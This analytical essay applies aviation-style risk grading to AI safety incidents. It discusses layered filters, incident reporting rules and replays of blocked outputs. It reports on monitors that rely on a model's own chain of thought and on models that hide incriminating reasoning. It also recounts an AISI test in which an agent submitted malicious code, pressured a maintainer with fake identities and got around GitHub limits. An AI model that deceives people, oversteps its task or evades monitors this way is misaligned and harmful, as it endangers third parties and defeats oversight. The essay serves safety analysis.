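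OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". That is sensible, but separate training does not prove that they fail in different cases. Some safeguards also rely on the model they monitor. The monitor for agents reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. The monitor depends on the model's own text much as an air traffic controller's screen depends on the aircraft's own transponder.

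### What incident rules record

AI laws and reporting schemes mostly apply only to harm that has already happened, so they rarely cover a blocked output. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definitions these laws and schemes use.

| Rule | What counts | Would a blocked output count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | No |
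| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Mostly actual harm, but also certain deception by a model | Only in one narrow case |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | California's definition | Only in the same case |
| OECD, "AI incident" | An event that leads to one of the listed harms | No |

California's narrow case covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be hurt, so a developer might have to report such an event even if a last safeguard stopped it. An ordinary blocked answer about a virus would not qualify, even if little protection remained behind the filter.

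The OECD also has a category for potential harm, called hazards, but it is very broad. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, covers the mere release of a model because the model could cause serious harm. A dangerous answer that reached the last filter would presumably fit the same category, which doesn't distinguish events by how close they came to an accident.

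Sidhu and colleagues compare reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The common elements they describe are the timeline, the systems involved, the causes and the impact, and do not include the safeguards that remained. Their own proposed template has an optional field for safeguards relevant to the incident, where a reporter could add this information.

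Nuclear regulation shows that reporting rules can apply before harm occurs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that US rules require a report when certain safety systems activate. They also require one for anything that could have disabled the backup system for removing heat from a reactor, even if the reactor never needed that system. Applying the same approach to AI without a threshold would produce a report for every blocked message, including harmless ones. A workable version might cover only outputs that got past every safeguard except the last. A developer could identify these only if it logged what each safeguard did.

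## One last filter compared with several layers

Under the ERC, a blocked answer gets a good grade only if other sound safeguards were still in place when it was blocked.

Suppose a chat user wants to release a dangerous virus, already has the virus and a laboratory, and lacks only one piece of advice. The accident outcome is a release that kills many people, which belongs in the catastrophic row. Controls on pathogens, or an account ban after the user has the answer, would come too late to count as barriers.

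Four layers stand between the request and a usable answer: an input filter, the model's trained refusal, a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity, and an output filter that checks the finished text.

### Three versions that ended without harm

| What happened | What remained | Column | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input filter blocked the request | The input filter and three sound layers behind it | Effective | 50 |
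| The answer got past every layer except the output filter | The output filter | Minimal, or limited if tests have proved the filter strong | 502 or 102 |
| The answer got past every layer, but the user happened not to act | Only luck | Not effective | 2500 |

These grades are illustrative, and no developer has assigned them. Nobody was hurt in any of the three versions, so ranking incidents by harm would treat them all alike. Counting blocked messages would be worse, because it would leave out the most dangerous version, in which no filter blocked anything.

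The analyst reached the index of 50 by assuming that the three layers behind the input filter were sound. The request never reached those layers, so this event did not test them. If tests showed that all three tend to miss the same disguised requests, "limited" would be a better rating and the index would rise to 102.

The output filter on its own resembles a collision alert in crowded airspace, which the ARMS group rated "minimal". But a filter can hold the text until it has finished checking, whereas a crew has only seconds to respond. That is a reason to rate a filter "limited" if it has a strong record on harmful answers that the other three layers missed. Catching about 300 of these in a row would be reasonable evidence that the filter fails less than once in 100 times (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Without such evidence, the analyst should use 502.

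A developer that finds the answer in its logs a week later knows only that it has heard of no harm, and the user may still act on the answer. Airlines rarely have this problem, because they know that their aircraft landed. The index is 2500 either way, but the developer may have time to prevent an accident.

### What "several layers stopped it" can mean

An incident report might state that several layers stopped an output, but this could mean that the input filter blocked the request and the layers after it were not used. The analyst can credit those later layers if there is evidence that they would have worked.

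It could also mean that several layers flagged the same answer at once. This is better evidence, because each layer recognised the actual text, but how much credit the layers deserve depends on how the developer combined them. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful answer in ten and fail independently. If either flag is enough to block the answer, the pair misses one in 100. If the system blocks an answer only when both filters flag it, perhaps to avoid blocking harmless users, it misses 19 in 100 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), more than one filter alone. Both filters may also have reacted to the same detail, such as the name of the virus, in which case a user who left it out might get past both.

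Finally, the answer may have got past several layers before the last one stopped it. The failed layers don't count as remaining barriers, however many there were. Their failures also cast doubt on the last filter, because they suggest that filters are less reliable on this kind of request.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 800 are obvious and 200 are disguised. Each of four layers misses 2% of the obvious requests and 42% of the disguised ones, so any one layer used alone would miss 16 + 84 = 100 requests, or one in ten. About 15 requests get past the first three layers, nearly all of them disguised (200 × 0.42³ ≈ 14.8). The last layer misses 42% of those, so about six reach the user as answers. A developer that relied on the overall rate of one in ten would have expected the last layer to miss only one or two of the 15. This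 can happen even if the layers share no equipment, as long as the same requests are hard for all of them to catch.

### Number against robustness

The three overlapping barriers in the earlier calculation together let through one case in 25. A single filter that misses one in 100 lets through a quarter as many. An analyst who only counted layers would rank the two in the wrong order. They might rate the three barriers "effective" and would rate the single filter "limited" at most.

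Having several filters still has some value, because a developer can leave a single filter switched off by mistake. If the strong filter does not run on 3% of the traffic, it misses everything in that 3% and one in 100 of the rest. That is about 4% in total, which is no better than three overlapping filters that always run. Such a gap occurred with Anthropic's contractor chats.

In this example, halving the strong filter's miss rate would reduce the total only from 4.0% to 3.5%. Adding an independent filter that misses one request in ten would reduce it to 0.4%, even though the new filter is much weaker.

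### Why the grade must cover near variants

A deterministic filter gives the same result every time it runs on the same text, so if it blocked an answer, the chance that it would have missed that exact answer is zero. The ERC holds the circumstances of an event fixed, so on a strict reading every deterministic filter that blocked something was a perfect barrier.

Aviation largely avoids this problem because a crew that reacted in time today might react too late on an identical approach. To grade a filter, the analyst has to consider how it would have handled slightly different texts, which again raises Nisula's question of which events are similar enough to count. These texts could include the same request in other words, in another language or about another virus, and the filter might miss a different share of each.

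The answer for an output filter is reasonably narrow. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request could easily have produced a different text. The analyst can have the model answer the same request 200 more times in a secure test environment and count how many answers the filter misses. If it misses six, its failure rate for this event is about 3%. Only chance varies, as in Nisula's exception for loading errors, so the result stays close to the risk on the day.

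An input filter reads the request, so the analyst has to vary the user's words. This takes more judgement, because nobody knows what the user might have written instead. The analyst should record the variants with the grade, so that a colleague who disagrees can test a different set.

### Users who try again

A determined user can reword a request until a version gets through, whereas bad weather doesn't adapt to an aircraft's defences. If a filter misses one variant in 100 at random, a user who tries fifty has about a 39% chance of success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and one who learns from each block may do better.

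If one event includes all of a user's rewordings, the analyst should rate the filter over the whole series of attempts. Account monitoring then becomes more valuable. If the developer bans users after five blocked attempts, the user's chance of getting past the filter falls to about 5%, unless they open another account. If there was no limit and the user gave up after five attempts, the analyst should treat that as luck and give no credit for it.

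A long series of blocks is also evidence that the filter is strong. A filter that misses one variant in ten would have about a 0.5% chance of blocking fifty in a row, so a filter that blocks fifty probably misses fewer than one in ten variants of this user's wording.

### More blocks than analysts can grade

An airline may have thousands of reports, while a large AI service could block far more messages than that every day. Suppose it blocks a million in a day, and 2,000 of them had reached the last filter. Grading just those 2,000 by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 330 hours.

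Software can do much of the sorting if the developer logs what each layer did. A program could assign each blocked answer to a provisional column based on which layer stopped it and which layers were running behind that one. Analysts could then review a sample from each group, every case where no layer blocked the answer, and any case that doesn't fit a template.

In 2026, after its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed one of the four because it left out the set of records containing that incident. An automated reviewer may also overlook the same things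 as the model it reviews, so people should still check some of the records it passes.

Adding up the indices would be a poor way to track so many events. A million blocks with an index of 50 each would total 50 million, the same as 20,000 events in which only luck prevented a catastrophe. The developer would learn more by counting the events in each column separately.

### Replaying an output through layers it never reached

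Unlike airlines, which cannot repeat a flight, AI developers can rerun an event to find out whether an untested barrier would have worked. If an input filter blocked a request, the developer can later give the request to the model without that filter, in a secure environment, and run any harmful answer through the remaining layers. The analyst then has some evidence about whether those layers work, instead of only assuming that they do.

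In September 2026, Anthropic published replays of this kind for three of its four incidents. The models had run without the safeguards that protect released products, so the company applied those safeguards to the logs afterwards.

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run | Would have blocked the run |
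| Check on each action before it runs | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% | Would have denied 55% |
| Monitor that reads the log afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The 1% is the most worrying result. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. In this case the monitor's output depended on the model's own account, so the monitor was a less independent barrier than a list of safeguards would have suggested.

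Replay can also show whether a good outcome was luck. The internal research model ended its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, letting it take up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. Given that result, an analyst who might have credited the model's training should treat its restraint as little more reliable than luck.

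A replay through a filter doesn't show what an agent would have done after a block, and in a small number of further runs Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. The developer also needs the version of the filter that existed on the day, because a newer one may catch what the old one missed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

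In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It also created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

If each run counts as one event, there were ten events. They were less independent than ten flights, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The grade below covers only the run with the malicious code.

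Submitting the code was an intermediate state, and the accident would have come when people installed it. In a separate Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic studied, the model published a malicious software package, fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. A similar series of break-ins seems the most credible accident here. The proposed scale for data and services does not mention break-ins, but the major row fits best. The catastrophic row could apply if a vital public service relied on the project, but an outside analyst cannot check this because the published accounts do not name the project.

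| Barrier | What it did |
|---|---|
| The model's training | Failed to keep the agent within its task |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Switched off on purpose, to measure what the model could do |
| Limits on internet access | Absent, because AISI allowed access on purpose |
| Live monitoring of the run | Absent |
| GitHub's restrictions | The agent got around some of them |
| The maintainer's review | Held |
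| AISI's general security monitoring | Raised the alarm late, after the agent had submitted the code |

Barriers that were absent or switched off don't count. The project is hosted on GitHub, and its maintainer's review was the stopping barrier. This was more than luck, because open-source projects review contributions partly to keep out harmful code.

Few other barriers remained. Security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody knows whether this would have happened before anyone installed the code if the maintainer had accepted it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, but that would not have protected less careful users. The Record reports that a smaller model, which summarised Mythos 5's reasoning, at one point appeared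 to refuse to continue because the plans involved deceiving people. This did not stop the agent, so it was at most a missed warning.

UK AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. "Minimal" therefore fits best, which gives an index of 101 in the major row or 502 in the catastrophic row. If red starts at 500, whether the event is yellow or red depends on who uses the unnamed project. An analyst who thought most maintainers would have given in to the pressure could argue for "not effective", which would raise the two values to 500 and 2500.

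The rating does not depend on whether Mythos 5 recognised the maintainer as a real person, which AISI could not establish. That question matters more for preventing the next event. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the event for AISI to investigate it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They gave the model a summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, then let it continue for up to 50 turns with simulated responses. They also edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise.

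Even with sixteen such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. But when they asked the model directly, it took only about four edits for the model to answer more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside its task. An analyst who had tested the model's training only by asking questions would have greatly overestimated the strength of this barrier.

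Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. But GPT-5.5 had often continued the attack in replays of the real event. The results may differ partly because the replays started when the attack was almost complete, while the scenarios started earlier. The replays are therefore more useful for an ERC grade, and the scenarios for a SIRA.

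A model may have a low attack rate in the scenarios for reasons other than restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, so they might attack more often without such obstacles. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

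The replays do not show how strong the stopping barrier was. Researchers can restart a model from any point in its log, but they cannot replay the maintainer's decision, and a simulator wrote the maintainer's replies in these experiments. Researchers still have to judge how many other maintainers would have refused the same code under the same pressure from several fake accounts.
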